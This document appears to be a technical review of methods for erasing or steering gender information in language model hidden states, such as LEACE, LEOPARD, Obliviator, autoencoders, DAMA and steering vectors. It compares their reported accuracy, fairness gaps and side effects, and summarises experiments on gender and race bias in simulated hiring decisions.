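Avitan and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, using 12,000 biographies from Bias in Bios and hidden states from each model's middle layer. Results after LEACE varied widely. The nonlinear probe scored 88.9% on Llama-3.2-3B, 63.8% on Gemma-2-9B and 53.9%, exactly chance, on Gemma-3-12B.

The Gemma-3-12B result is probably a failure of the probe. When the researchers applied a further projection on top of LEACE, a new probe scored 60.6%. A projection cannot add information about gender, so the earlier probe must have missed some. A probe's accuracy sets only a lower limit on leakage, so a score at chance shows only that one probe failed to find gender information.

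### Matching whole distributions

If unequal distributions are the problem, one remedy is to match the distributions themselves. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with LEOPARD, which is still a projection. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and LEOPARD looks for the projection that makes the vectors for women and men as similar as possible. It measures the remaining difference as

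MMD² = E[k(w, w')] + E[k(m, m')] − 2E[k(w, m)]

where w and w' are the projected vectors of two women, and m and m' those of two men. The function k measures similarity: it is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions are identical, a woman's vector is on average as similar to men's vectors as to other women's, and the total is zero. With the kind of k that Saillenfest and Lemberger use, the total is zero only in that case. They got the best results by applying a version of LEACE first, because LEOPARD alone struggled to remove strong linear signals.

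With 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions left, a nonlinear probe identified gender with 55.9% accuracy, down from 99.4% (chance was 53.5%). But accuracy on occupations also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. With only 50 dimensions left, both accuracies were 54.1%. Accuracy on occupations falls this much because a projection can only delete a direction, not rearrange the values along it. To hide the difference between groups A and B in the example above, a projection would have to delete x, along with anything else that x encodes.

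A nonlinear edit has more freedom. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a neural network to rewrite the vectors. Their measure of what remains is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between nonlinear features of the vector and features of the gender label. With suitable features, it is zero only if the vector and gender are statistically independent. Obliviator alternates between two steps:

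1. Train the network to make HSIC with gender low and HSIC with the original vectors high. If occupation labels are available, the network also tries to keep HSIC with occupation high.
2. Recombine the network's outputs into features that correlate strongly with the information to keep and have no covariance with gender. These features are the input to the next round.

Some earlier methods also used nonlinear features, but they computed a fixed set and then erased gender from it linearly. This stops linear classifiers from recovering gender from those features, but a nonlinear classifier can still recover it by combining them. In Akbari and colleagues' tests on Bias in Bios, the best earlier method left gender accuracy 8 points above chance on standard BERT and 14 points above on a version fine-tuned to predict occupations. Obliviator came close to chance on both.

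### Small steps among real hidden states

Avitan and colleagues take a different approach to protecting other information. They assume that the hidden states produced by real text occupy only a small part of the available space, and that an edit does less damage if it stays there. Their method, MANCE, works as follows:

1. Train a nonlinear gender probe. For each hidden state, compute the direction in which a small change would most affect the probe's prediction.
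2. Find the nearest unedited hidden states and the main directions in which these neighbours vary.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those main directions, and reduce the hidden state's component along it. Each move is at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours.

The method runs 60 rounds of small moves and trains a new probe every eight rounds. A variant called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the variances for women and men differ most. These two steps lowered average accuracy at predicting gender to 68.7%, and the rounds then lowered it to 53.9%, which is chance. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell by only 1.4 points on average.

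These figures are probably optimistic. Avitan and colleagues used the test data itself to choose which round to report for each model, picking the one with the least leakage among those that lowered occupation accuracy by at most five points. They also trained their probe for only 200 steps. MANCE++ reduced the probe to chance on 12 of the 13 models when they allowed a five-point loss, but on only 3 when they allowed a one-point loss.

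### An autoencoder that receives gender separately

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a vector and then reconstruct it. The encoder turns the original vector x into a shorter vector z. The decoder receives z together with the correct gender label c and has to reproduce x. Training minimises

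reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(z, c)

where λ sets the weight of erasure. Because the decoder gets the gender label separately, the encoder can leave gender out of z without making the reconstruction worse. The reconstruction error encourages it to keep everything else. The erased vector is z, and the method does not need occupation labels.

The table compares results on BERT vectors from Bias in Bios. The figures for Obliviator come from Simai and colleagues, who tested it with the same probes they used for their own method. Saillenfest and Lemberger used different probes for LEOPARD, so small differences between its rows and the others mean little.

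| Edit | Gender accuracy (%) | Occupation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56 | about 74 |
| Always guessing the most common answer | about 54 | about 30 |

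The autoencoder clearly kept the most information about occupation. Simai and colleagues also tried to predict gender from its vectors with three other kinds of classifier, and none was more than 56.8% accurate. However, they reported the best of five training runs, and erasure was less complete on some other models. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe still predicted gender with about 63% accuracy, while accuracy on occupations was about 81%.

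A more sensitive test also found traces of an erased concept. Simai and colleagues erased race from vectors of tweets and then tested statistically whether the resulting vectors were independent of race. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never detected a dependence. With samples of 5,000, it detected one in 13 of 20 samples on one dataset and 10 of 20 on another. The researchers did not report this test for gender, but the result confirms that vectors can still contain some of an erased concept even when several probes fail to detect it.

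Most of these experiments pass one vector per text to a separate classifier. Putting the edited vectors back into a working model is harder. Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator may return vectors of a different length, which the next layer could not accept. In an experiment on toxic language, Simai and colleagues replaced the final hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B with the autoencoder's reconstructions. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. The text was unusable even when the decoder received the original label, so the cause was reconstruction error.

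### Why complete erasure costs accuracy

When gender and occupation are correlated, removing all information about gender also removes some information about occupation. Suppose 80 of 100 women are nurses and 20 are surgeons, and the numbers are reversed for 100 men. Anyone who saw only the output of a perfect occupation classifier could guess gender with 80% accuracy by assuming that nurses are women and surgeons are men.

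Suppose 80 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men are nurses. If the vectors contain no information about gender, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of women and men as nurses. If that share is 50%, at least 30 women and 30 men receive the wrong label. If it is 60%, at least 20 women and 40 men do. Every possible share produces at least 60 errors among the 200 people, so no classifier can exceed 70% accuracy, regardless of the erasure method.

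Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator preserved more information about occupation in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters than in BERT. They suggest that how much of this information is lost when gender is erased reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and occupation. This is partly right, since a model that stores the two more separately should lose less information about occupation. But the limit in the nurse and surgeon example comes from the data and applies to every model.

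Simai and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for their autoencoder, but it depends on an assumption that rules out this conflict. They assume that gender, c, and everything else in the text, u, together determine the vector x, that x in turn determines both, and that u is independent of c. If z is independent of gender, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

The left side is the information that z contains about x. H(X | C) is the uncertainty about x for someone who knows the gender, and H(X | Z, C) is the uncertainty for someone who also knows z. If the decoder reconstructs x perfectly from z and c, the last term is zero, and z contains as much information about x as any gender-independent function of x can. Under the assumption about u, this means that z loses only gender.

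In Bias in Bios, occupation is part of u and correlates with gender, so the assumption is false. Simai and colleagues simulated such a violation with three hidden features and a concept that depended on one of them. The probe's accuracy stayed at chance at every strength of dependence. The two unrelated features remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the related one became harder to recover as the dependence grew. The method evidently also removes information that correlates with the erased concept, which for biographies would include some information about occupation.

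The simulation is encouraging, but it does not show that the theorem applies to real biographies. The theorem also describes perfect reconstruction and perfect independence, which actual training only approximates.

### Gaps between women and men in the same occupation

Low leakage matters mainly if it makes decisions fairer. On Bias in Bios, researchers usually measure fairness by the gap between women's and men's true positive rates. The true positive rate for female surgeons, for example, is the share of them that a classifier correctly labels as surgeons. Researchers subtract the men's rate from the women's in each occupation, square the differences, average the squares over the 28 occupations and take the square root. A result of 0.10 means a typical gap of ten percentage points.

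They also correlate the gap in each occupation with the share of women in it. A high positive correlation means the classifier recognises women best in occupations where women are common, so its errors follow the stereotype.

| Vectors that the occupation classifier uses | Occupation accuracy (%) | Gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ravfogel and colleagues' tests* | | | |
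| BERT, unedited | 79.1 | 0.145 | 0.81 |
| BERT, R-LACE, one direction removed | 78.9 | 0.109 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, unedited | 85.1 | 0.123 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, R-LACE, one direction removed | 85.1 | 0.117 | 0.79 |
| *Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests* | | | |
| BERT, unedited | 79.5 | 0.156 | 0.84 |
| BERT, LEOPARD, 350 dimensions kept | 72.7 | 0.104 | 0.27 |
| BERT, LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 0.082 | 0.01 |

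Removing one direction with R-LACE made gender linearly unpredictable and reduced the gap on standard BERT by a quarter, with almost no loss of accuracy. The gap barely changed on a BERT model fine-tuned to predict occupations. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the connection between leakage and these gaps is "not clear cut".

LEOPARD with 350 dimensions reduced the gap by a third but lowered accuracy by almost seven points. Its advantage was clearer in the correlation, which fell from 0.84 to 0.27. The remaining errors still differed between women and men but followed the stereotype much less closely.

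Simai and colleagues' results also suggest that nonlinear methods have only a small advantage on this measure. They converted women's vectors into male ones by giving the decoder the label "male", then passed them to an occupation classifier trained on the original vectors. The gap on BERT was 0.105, compared with 0.109 for a linear method that shifted the women's vectors so that their mean matched the men's. The differences on two larger models were similarly small.

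### Why a linear classifier can still produce gaps

On standard BERT, there was still a gap between women's and men's true positive rates, even though the occupation classifier that Ravfogel and colleagues used was built from linear functions. One reason is that these rates are compared within a single occupation, where linear information about gender can remain after an edit fitted to the whole dataset.

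The number of occupations also affects whether a classifier's output can reveal gender. A log-linear classifier computes one weighted sum for each class, converts the sums into probabilities and picks the most probable class. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2023), Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell proved that if linear predictors cannot recover a concept from the vectors, then under certain assumptions the output of a two-class log-linear classifier does not reveal it either. They also showed that the output can reveal the concept when there are more than two classes.

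With two classes, the classifier's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) are a single weighted sum of the vector's entries. Predicting gender linearly from the log-odds is therefore a way of predicting it linearly from the vector, which erasure already prevents.

Three classes are enough to break this protection. Take groups A and B again, and suppose that a classifier computes these scores:

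- nurse: −x
- teacher: 2
- surgeon: x

Everyone in group A has x = −1 or x = +1, so "teacher" always has the highest score. In group B, people at −3 get "nurse" and people at +3 get "surgeon". Each score is linear in x and the groups have equal means, yet the predicted occupation always reveals the group. "Teacher" covers an interval with a boundary on each side, which a single threshold cannot produce. Bias in Bios has 28 classes, so its classifiers can divide the space into many such regions.

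The two-class result also depends on its assumptions. If a two-class classifier outputs only its decision, using a threshold of x = 2, that decision predicts the group with 75% accuracy, as in the first example.

### Complete erasure does not close the gaps

Even perfect nonlinear erasure would not generally produce equal true positive rates. In the example of 100 women and 100 men, 80 of the women and 20 of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. Suppose that a classifier labels a fraction *a* of nurses and a fraction *b* of surgeons as nurses, with no gap between women and men. It then labels 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* of the women and 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* of the men as nurses. If the vectors contain no gender information, these two fractions must be equal, so *a* must equal *b*. The classifier would then be as likely to label a surgeon as a nurse as it is to label a nurse correctly, which makes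 it useless.

A remaining gap therefore does not prove that erasure failed. Saillenfest and Lemberger similarly warn that the measure can mislead when gender and occupation are highly correlated. They also report demographic parity, which compares how often the classifier assigns each occupation to women and to men, whatever their actual occupations. They sum the absolute differences over all occupations. If the vectors contained no gender information, the total would be zero apart from sampling error.

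LEOPARD reduced this total from 0.57 to 0.29 when it kept 50 dimensions. The gender probe was only 0.6 points above chance on the same kind of vectors, but the predicted occupations of women and men still differed noticeably. A probe's accuracy can understate how much gender information remains, because weak cues often don't change which gender it predicts.

### Erasure without gender labels

All the methods so far need a gender label for each person in the training data, which companies often do not record or may not be allowed to use. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses self-descriptions that people write on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Its method, H-SAL, computes the covariance between the vectors for answers and the vectors for their authors' self-descriptions, then projects out the 50 directions in which the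 two vary together most strongly. The idea is that self-descriptions contain indirect cues about gender, nationality and status, so these directions should include the ones that cause bias.

The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether users would rate an answer as helpful. They inferred gender from display names, but only to measure the gaps and to compare against SAL, a linear method that uses gender labels. The table shows the gap in percentage points, averaged over BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

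| Community | No erasure | 50 random directions | SAL, with gender labels | H-SAL, without gender labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackOverflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| SuperUser | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| English | 9.9 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 9.5 |

H-SAL halved a small gap on Mathematics but increased an even smaller one on StackOverflow. On SuperUser, it did little better than deleting random directions. The helpfulness predictions were at most 58.8% accurate to begin with, compared with about 50% for guessing, and H-SAL lowered their accuracy by 0.7 to 2.4 points. H-SAL worked much better for other attributes. On StackOverflow, it cut the gap between users from different countries from 11.5 to 2.0 points. For gender, the largest gaps hardly changed, whether or not the method had gender labels.

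## Does the projection stop gendered text?

Projecting out gender usually narrows the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" after a neutral prompt, and in some models it nearly eliminates the gap. But the edit often removes too much. In LLaMA 7B, a projection that removed the effect of stereotypes on pronouns also removed most of the effect of words that specify gender, such as "waitress". Most experiments count only pronouns and gendered nouns, so they are weak evidence about how an edited model portrays women and men.

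### Information a model stores and information it uses

A probe can find gender information that the model does not use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a piece of information by erasing it, running the rest of the model on the edited hidden state, and checking whether the output changes.

*Amnesic Probing* tested this kind of projection on BERT, with grammatical properties instead of gender. It used INLP to erase each property from the final hidden states, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, it deleted the same number of random directions, because any large deletion does some damage.

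| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Always guessing the most common answer (%) | Word accuracy, unedited (%) | Word accuracy, random directions deleted (%) | Word accuracy, property erased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

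The probe was good at finding where phrases start, but erasing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the model depended on the property. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and erased phrase starts at a middle layer, prediction accuracy fell slightly. So a finding that a model does not use a property applies only to the layer and task tested.

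A change in the output is also ambiguous, because the erased directions may encode information other than the property being studied. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that a probe put some weight on unrelated features even in a setting designed to favour it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the edited model and retraining its last step. In the part-of-speech experiment, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the edit had removed little else of importance. The gender experiments described below did not include this check.

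### From a hidden state to a pronoun

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear predictors may still recover gender after linear erasure. The location of the edit partly determines whether the remaining gender information can affect the text.

Suppose the edit is at the very end of the model, on the vector h from which it computes the next word. The model chooses a word the way a log-linear classifier chooses an occupation, so the log-odds of "he" against "she" are

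log [P(he) / P(she)] = (w_he − w_she)·h

where w_he and w_she are the weights for the two words. If erasure has made the average h the same for texts about women and texts about men, the average log-odds must be the same too, whatever nonlinear traces of gender remain in h.

Erasure removes the dependence on gender, but it can leave a general bias towards men, because equal log-odds are not necessarily balanced. If the shared average favours "he", the model will tend to write "he" about mothers and fathers alike.

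The formula also covers only two words, while a model chooses among tens of thousands. Linear erasure does not fully keep gender out of a choice among more than two options. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell tested this on BERT vectors from the Bias in Bios dataset after erasing gender with R-LACE. Classifiers with four to eight labels, trained specifically to expose gender, recovered almost all of it. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions revealed far less. A language model's vocabulary is large enough to allow such leaks, but nothing in its training encourages them after an edit.

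An edit in an earlier layer protects less, because later layers can rebuild what it removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

### Projecting LLaMA's feed-forward weights

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2024), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, looked for the blocks in Meta's LLaMA models that carry stereotypes. They added noise to the profession in prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because", then restored the original output of one block at a time to see which blocks brought back the stereotyped pronouns. In the 7-billion-parameter model, restoring the feed-forward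 blocks in layers 18 to 25 of 32 had a notably strong effect at the end of the prompt.

Their method, DAMA, edits the weights of these and nearby blocks:

1. For each prompt, find the block outputs that would make the model continue with "he", "she" or "they".
2. Find the directions in the block's normal outputs that correlate most strongly with those three targets.
3. Multiply the block's output matrix by a projection that removes these directions, then move on to the next layer.

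In LLaMA 7B they removed 256 directions in each of layers 21 to 29. To measure the effect, they fitted the equation

P(he) − P(she) = a_s·x_s + a_f·x_f + b

to professions that they had not used for the edit. Here x_s and x_f are human ratings of a word's stereotypical and factual gender, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The coefficients a_s and a_f give the effect of each on the pronoun, and b is the model's general lean towards "he". An ideal edit would bring a_s and b to zero and leave a_f alone.

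| LLaMA model | Stereotype effect a_s, before → after | Factual effect a_f, before → after | Lean towards "he" b, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 0.072 → −0.006 |
| 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 0.070 → 0.059 |
| 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 0.092 → 0.059 |
| 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 0.095 → 0.100 |

In the 7B model the stereotype effect disappeared, but so did 88% of the factual effect. The edit was hardly more selective in the larger models. In LLaMA 30B, for example, the stereotype effect fell by 60% and the factual effect by 50%. Limisiewicz and colleagues had chosen to edit the later layers partly because these seemed to carry less factual gender information, but that choice evidently wasn't enough to separate the two effects.

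Scores on other tests changed much less. On WinoBias, LLaMA 7B was originally 40.3 points more accurate on sentences that fit the stereotype than on those that go against it, and DAMA narrowed this gap only to 31.5 points. The StereoSet score fell from 71.9 to 69.3, where 50 is balanced. The near-zero result therefore holds for short prompts of the kind used to fit the edit, but most of the bias measured by other tests remained. DAMA also leaves the attention blocks unedited, so they can still pass gender information along. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose moderately, from 26.1 to 28.9.

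### A gender vector found without labels

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, found a gender direction from the model's own predictions instead of from labelled texts. They asked it which gender a sentence indicates and supplied the beginning of the answer, such as "The gender mentioned is". For each sentence they computed

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

Sentences with s above 0.05 form the female group, those below −0.05 form the male group, and the rest are neutral. The vector for the female group is a weighted average:

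v_F = Σ s(h − h₀) / Σ s

where h is the last token's hidden state and h₀ is the average hidden state in the neutral group. They computed a male vector in the same way, scaled both to length one and took the difference. Because s acts as a weight, sentences that produce a more confident answer count for more. The vector is therefore tied to gender that affects the output.

Cyberey and colleagues then removed each hidden state's component along this vector, at every token but in only one layer. The table shows their bias score, the root mean square of s, on separate prompts of the same kind. The middle column uses the ordinary difference between group means.

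| Model | Unedited | Difference between means | Weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The scores fell in every model, and the weighted vector usually worked better. But the score is a poor measure of bias. Most of the original sentences contained words such as "woman" or "he", and Cyberey and colleagues replaced these with neutral terms in only half of the dataset. When a sentence states a gender, the correct answer has an s close to 1 or −1. A model that answered those sentences perfectly and stayed neutral on the other half would score √0.5, or about 0.71, which is worse than any model in the table.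 Mistral-Nemo's score of 0.02 must mean that it stopped reporting gender even where the text states it.

The tests on other tasks are more relevant to stereotypes. In one, Qwen-1.8B had to fill in the pronoun in sentences such as "The surgeon assured the patient that __ would do the best possible job". The model's bias on these sentences correlated well (0.82) with the projection onto the gender vector. However, most projections were on the female side, even for sentences where the model favoured "he", so the edit under-corrected those sentences.

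Cyberey and colleagues fixed this by first subtracting the average hidden state of a third of the test examples and then removing 1.5 times the gender component. This moved more of the bias scores close to zero. Removing twice the component gave the model equal and opposite biases, which is good evidence that the vector has a causal effect on pronouns. But an edit that needs a new average and a new strength for each task is hard to use in a general-purpose model, where the next task is unknown.

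They also asked Qwen-1.8B what a person with a given first name does for work in a given industry. Before the edit, the jobs whose frequency differed most between feminine and masculine names included "software engineer" in technology and "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. After the edit, most of the large gaps narrowed, and the model more often gave men vague titles such as "healthcare professional". This is the broadest result here, though it comes from one small model.

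### Steering gender in Llama-2-7B

Simai and colleagues tested edits that switch gender instead of erasing it. They prompted Llama-2-7B to continue biographies from Bias in Bios, and edited the final hidden state so that the text would continue as if the person had the other gender. They compared their autoencoder, which can reconstruct a hidden state with a different gender label, with three simpler edits. Mean matching shifts one group's average onto the other's. Activation addition adds a steering vector. MiMiC matches both the averages and the covariances of the two groups.

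After each edit, they trained new probes to recover the person's original gender. They also had the model generate 40 tokens, applying the edit at each one, and counted how many gendered words matched the new gender and how many matched the original.

| Edit | States that favour the new gender (%) | Original gender recovered by a new probe (%) | Perplexity | Words of the new / original gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
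| None | – | 78.1 | 2.28 | 27 / 13 |
| Mean matching | 81.4 | 93.8 | – | – |
| Activation addition | 92.6 | 99.3 | 2.36 | 32 / 3 |
| MiMiC | 90.2 | 89.1 | 3.53 | 109 / 0 |
| Autoencoder, full replacement | 99.2 | 63.3 | 8.97 | 8 / 0 |
| Autoencoder, difference only | 89.5 | – | 2.46 | 39 / 0 |

Activation addition made the model favour the new gender in 92.6% of cases, but a probe could still identify the original gender almost perfectly. The three simpler edits even made the original gender easier to recover than in the unedited model, probably because they move women's and men's hidden states differently, which adds a difference that a probe can detect. These edits are also reversible, since anyone who knows which vector was added can subtract it.

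Full replacement removed the most gender information, but it also reduced a probe's accuracy on professions from 56.2% to 49.5%. When it ran at every token, small reconstruction errors accumulated and perplexity almost quadrupled. Simai and colleagues avoided most of this damage by keeping the original hidden state and adding only the difference between two reconstructions:

h' = h + β[d(z, c') − d(z, c)]

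Here z is the encoded state, d is the decoder, c and c' are the original and new gender, and β sets the strength. Errors common to both reconstructions cancel. With β = 1, perplexity rose only to 2.46, and no words of the original gender remained.

None of these edits makes the text gender-neutral. MiMiC removed every word of the original gender, but the text contained 109 gendered words, compared with 40 without an edit.

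### Why removing one direction barely affected GPT-2

In an informal experiment with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the effect of projection depended on which direction was removed. A linear classifier on hidden states from the middle of the model distinguished sentences about women from sentences about men with 95% accuracy. Projecting out the classifier's direction lowered a new classifier's accuracy only to 90%, and the model's text hardly changed. It took the removal of more than five such directions to noticeably affect the model's use of gender. However, removing a single direction found by R-LACE lowered accuracy to about 50% and sometimes made the model write "she" where "he" was appropriate.

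The experimenter also measured how closely the model's pronouns followed the gender in the sentence, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1. The score was 0.87 before any edit, 0.82 after removing the classifier's direction and 0.73 after removing R-LACE's. Most of the model's use of gender remained after each edit.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* offers the best explanation for the classifier's weak effect. A classifier trained to find the widest gap between two groups depends mostly on the points nearest the boundary. Suppose women's hidden states are (1, 0) or (1, 20) and men's are (−1, 0) or (−1, −20), all equally common. The widest gap lies between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the classifier uses only the first entry. It classifies every state correctly, but projecting out its direction leaves the much larger difference in the second entry. If later layers rely mainly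 on that entry, the model's output will barely change.

The difference between the two means is (2, 20), which lies mostly along the second entry. Projecting it out makes the two groups identical in this example. R-LACE's direction in GPT-2 likewise had large differences in magnitude between women and men, while the classifier's direction separated them more cleanly.

Alternatively, GPT-2 may store gender redundantly, in many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues made a similar point when they introduced INLP, noting that several directions can each capture part of the same concept. R-LACE's success is consistent with this, because removing one direction can stop linear prediction of gender even if the model uses many. The classifier may also have learned features that only correlate with gender, such as topics, which would explain why removing its direction had little effect on pronouns.

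R-LACE's larger effect may come from damage to the model. In GPT-Neo-125M, a smaller open model, R-LACE found a direction along which the hidden states were extremely large, and removing it harmed the model's text on every subject. Such an edit would disrupt pronouns even if the direction had nothing specific to do with gender. R-LACE also gave different results from run to run, according to Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI who worked on a rival method. The drop from 0.87 to 0.73 could therefore reflect less use of gender, general damage to the model, or both.

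Random controls help show how much of a projection's effect comes from removing gender. INLP's advantage over Mean Projection on associations between names and topics disappeared when Haghighatkhah and colleagues added random projections to Mean Projection, so part of what looked like better debiasing came from deleting dimensions, regardless of what they encoded.

### Neurons and gender-neutral wording

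Some researchers edit individual neurons instead of directions. A neuron here is one entry of the vector inside a feed-forward block. Switching a neuron off removes what it adds to the hidden state, but not what other neurons add along the same direction.

Veloso and Schütze found that switching off gender neurons made personal pronouns much less likely and unrelated words, such as verbs, more likely. Switching off only the neurons linked to stereotypes did not change the models' final predictions, and switching off random neurons had no significant effect. The neurons that matter for stereotypes therefore seem to be largely the same ones that handle factual gender, a problem DAMA also had.

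Most of this work leaves out "they". *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for feminine, masculine and neutral neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The neurons it selects are clearly more active for one category than for the other two, and most are in the first few layers. It then tests the models by asking them to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form with the neurons for the other two categories turned off.

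Suppressing masculine and feminine neurons had small and inconsistent effects on neutral wording. On the larger of two datasets, the share of neutral words such as "they" and "person" rose by 0.22 percentage points in Qwen but fell by 0.31 points in Llama. On the smaller dataset, the share barely changed in either model. The prompt already asked for neutral wording, so there may have been little room to increase it.

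Human ratings were more favourable. Two annotators judged 200 outputs across all three target forms. One found the intended gender in 85% of the unedited outputs and 99% of the edited ones, and the other found it in 87% and 94%. One of them also thought the edited sentences kept the original meaning less often (86%, down from 93%).

### What pronoun counts miss

DAMA's measure and Cyberey and colleagues' score both subtract one probability from another, so they can shrink even when the relative bias has not changed. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2. If an edit lowers these to 0.06 and 0.02, the difference falls from 0.4 to 0.04, but "he" is still three times as likely as "she". The shift from pronouns to verbs that Veloso and Schütze observed could produce this result. Reporting the ratio as well as the difference would reveal the remaining bias.

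Word lists have different limitations. You et al. acknowledge that theirs may miss subtler forms of bias, and "they" counts as neutral even when it refers to several people. A pronoun count also cannot show whether a model gives women and men different jobs, skills or personalities. If a model wrote about a timid secretary called Emma and a brilliant engineer called James without using pronouns, most of the measures described here would find no bias. Only Cyberey et al.'s test of job titles looks at such content directly.

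## Does bias triggered by context survive?

A linear edit can remove much of the bias that appears only in realistic settings. When Karvonen and Marks simulated hiring decisions, adding details about the employer led most models to select more women than men for interviews, even when their résumés were the same. The largest gap among the models they could edit was 6.8 percentage points. Their edit reduced the gap to 2.4 points in that model and to about one point or less in the others, even though the gender directions came from a different dataset.

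There is much less evidence about other ways in which context can produce bias:

- **Realistic settings.** A model may treat women and men alike in a simple test but not when the prompt resembles real use.
- **Indirect cues.** A prompt may hint at someone's gender without stating it, for example through a hobby or a style of writing.
- **Descriptions of people.** A model may give women and men different traits or roles, for example in a story.

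Success in realistic settings does not guarantee success with indirect cues or descriptions, because the model may represent the relevant information along other directions.

### Hiring decisions with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés from the IT sector. They gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man, then asked a model whether to interview the candidate. The qualifications were identical, so a consistent difference in interview rates must come from the names and pronouns.

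In the simple version of the test, the prompt contained little more than the résumé and an instruction not to discriminate. The realistic versions added the job's location and a description of the company's culture, copied from the public careers pages of Meta, General Motors or Palantir. Some versions also told the model that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants, and instructed the model to accept only the top 10%.

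In the simple version, the four open models had gender gaps of less than one point, averaged over four anti-bias instructions. With Meta's description added, most models showed new or larger gaps in favour of women and Black candidates. The largest average gap, almost 12 points, was between Black and White candidates in Mistral Small 24B.

Gender gaps were usually smaller. With Meta's company description, women's interview rate was higher than men's by 6.8 points in Mistral Small, 6.1 in OpenAI's GPT-4o and 4.9 in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o already favoured women by 3.8 points in the simple version, so the description did not cause all of its gap.

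Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering shrank most of these gaps, but the gaps returned when the models were also told to be highly selective. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then favoured women by 7.8 points on average, more than they favoured Black candidates. With one of the instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of the women and 6.3% of the men.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model cited race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the candidate's identity changed. For one résumé, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her government experience was transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker" partly on the grounds that the same experience did not fit a technology company.

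### Why anti-bias instructions failed

Instructing the model not to use gender leaves the gender information in its hidden states, where it can still affect the decision. This explains how an instruction can fail, but not why it works in a simple prompt and fails in a longer one.

Meta's careers page includes phrases praising varied backgrounds, which might lead a model to favour under-represented groups. Karvonen and Marks tested this possible cause by deleting all of those phrases, but the gaps in the commercial models stayed about the same size.

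One of the four instructions explicitly forbade discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups. With that instruction and Meta's full description in the prompt, women still had an advantage of 4.1 points in Mistral Small and 5.8 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

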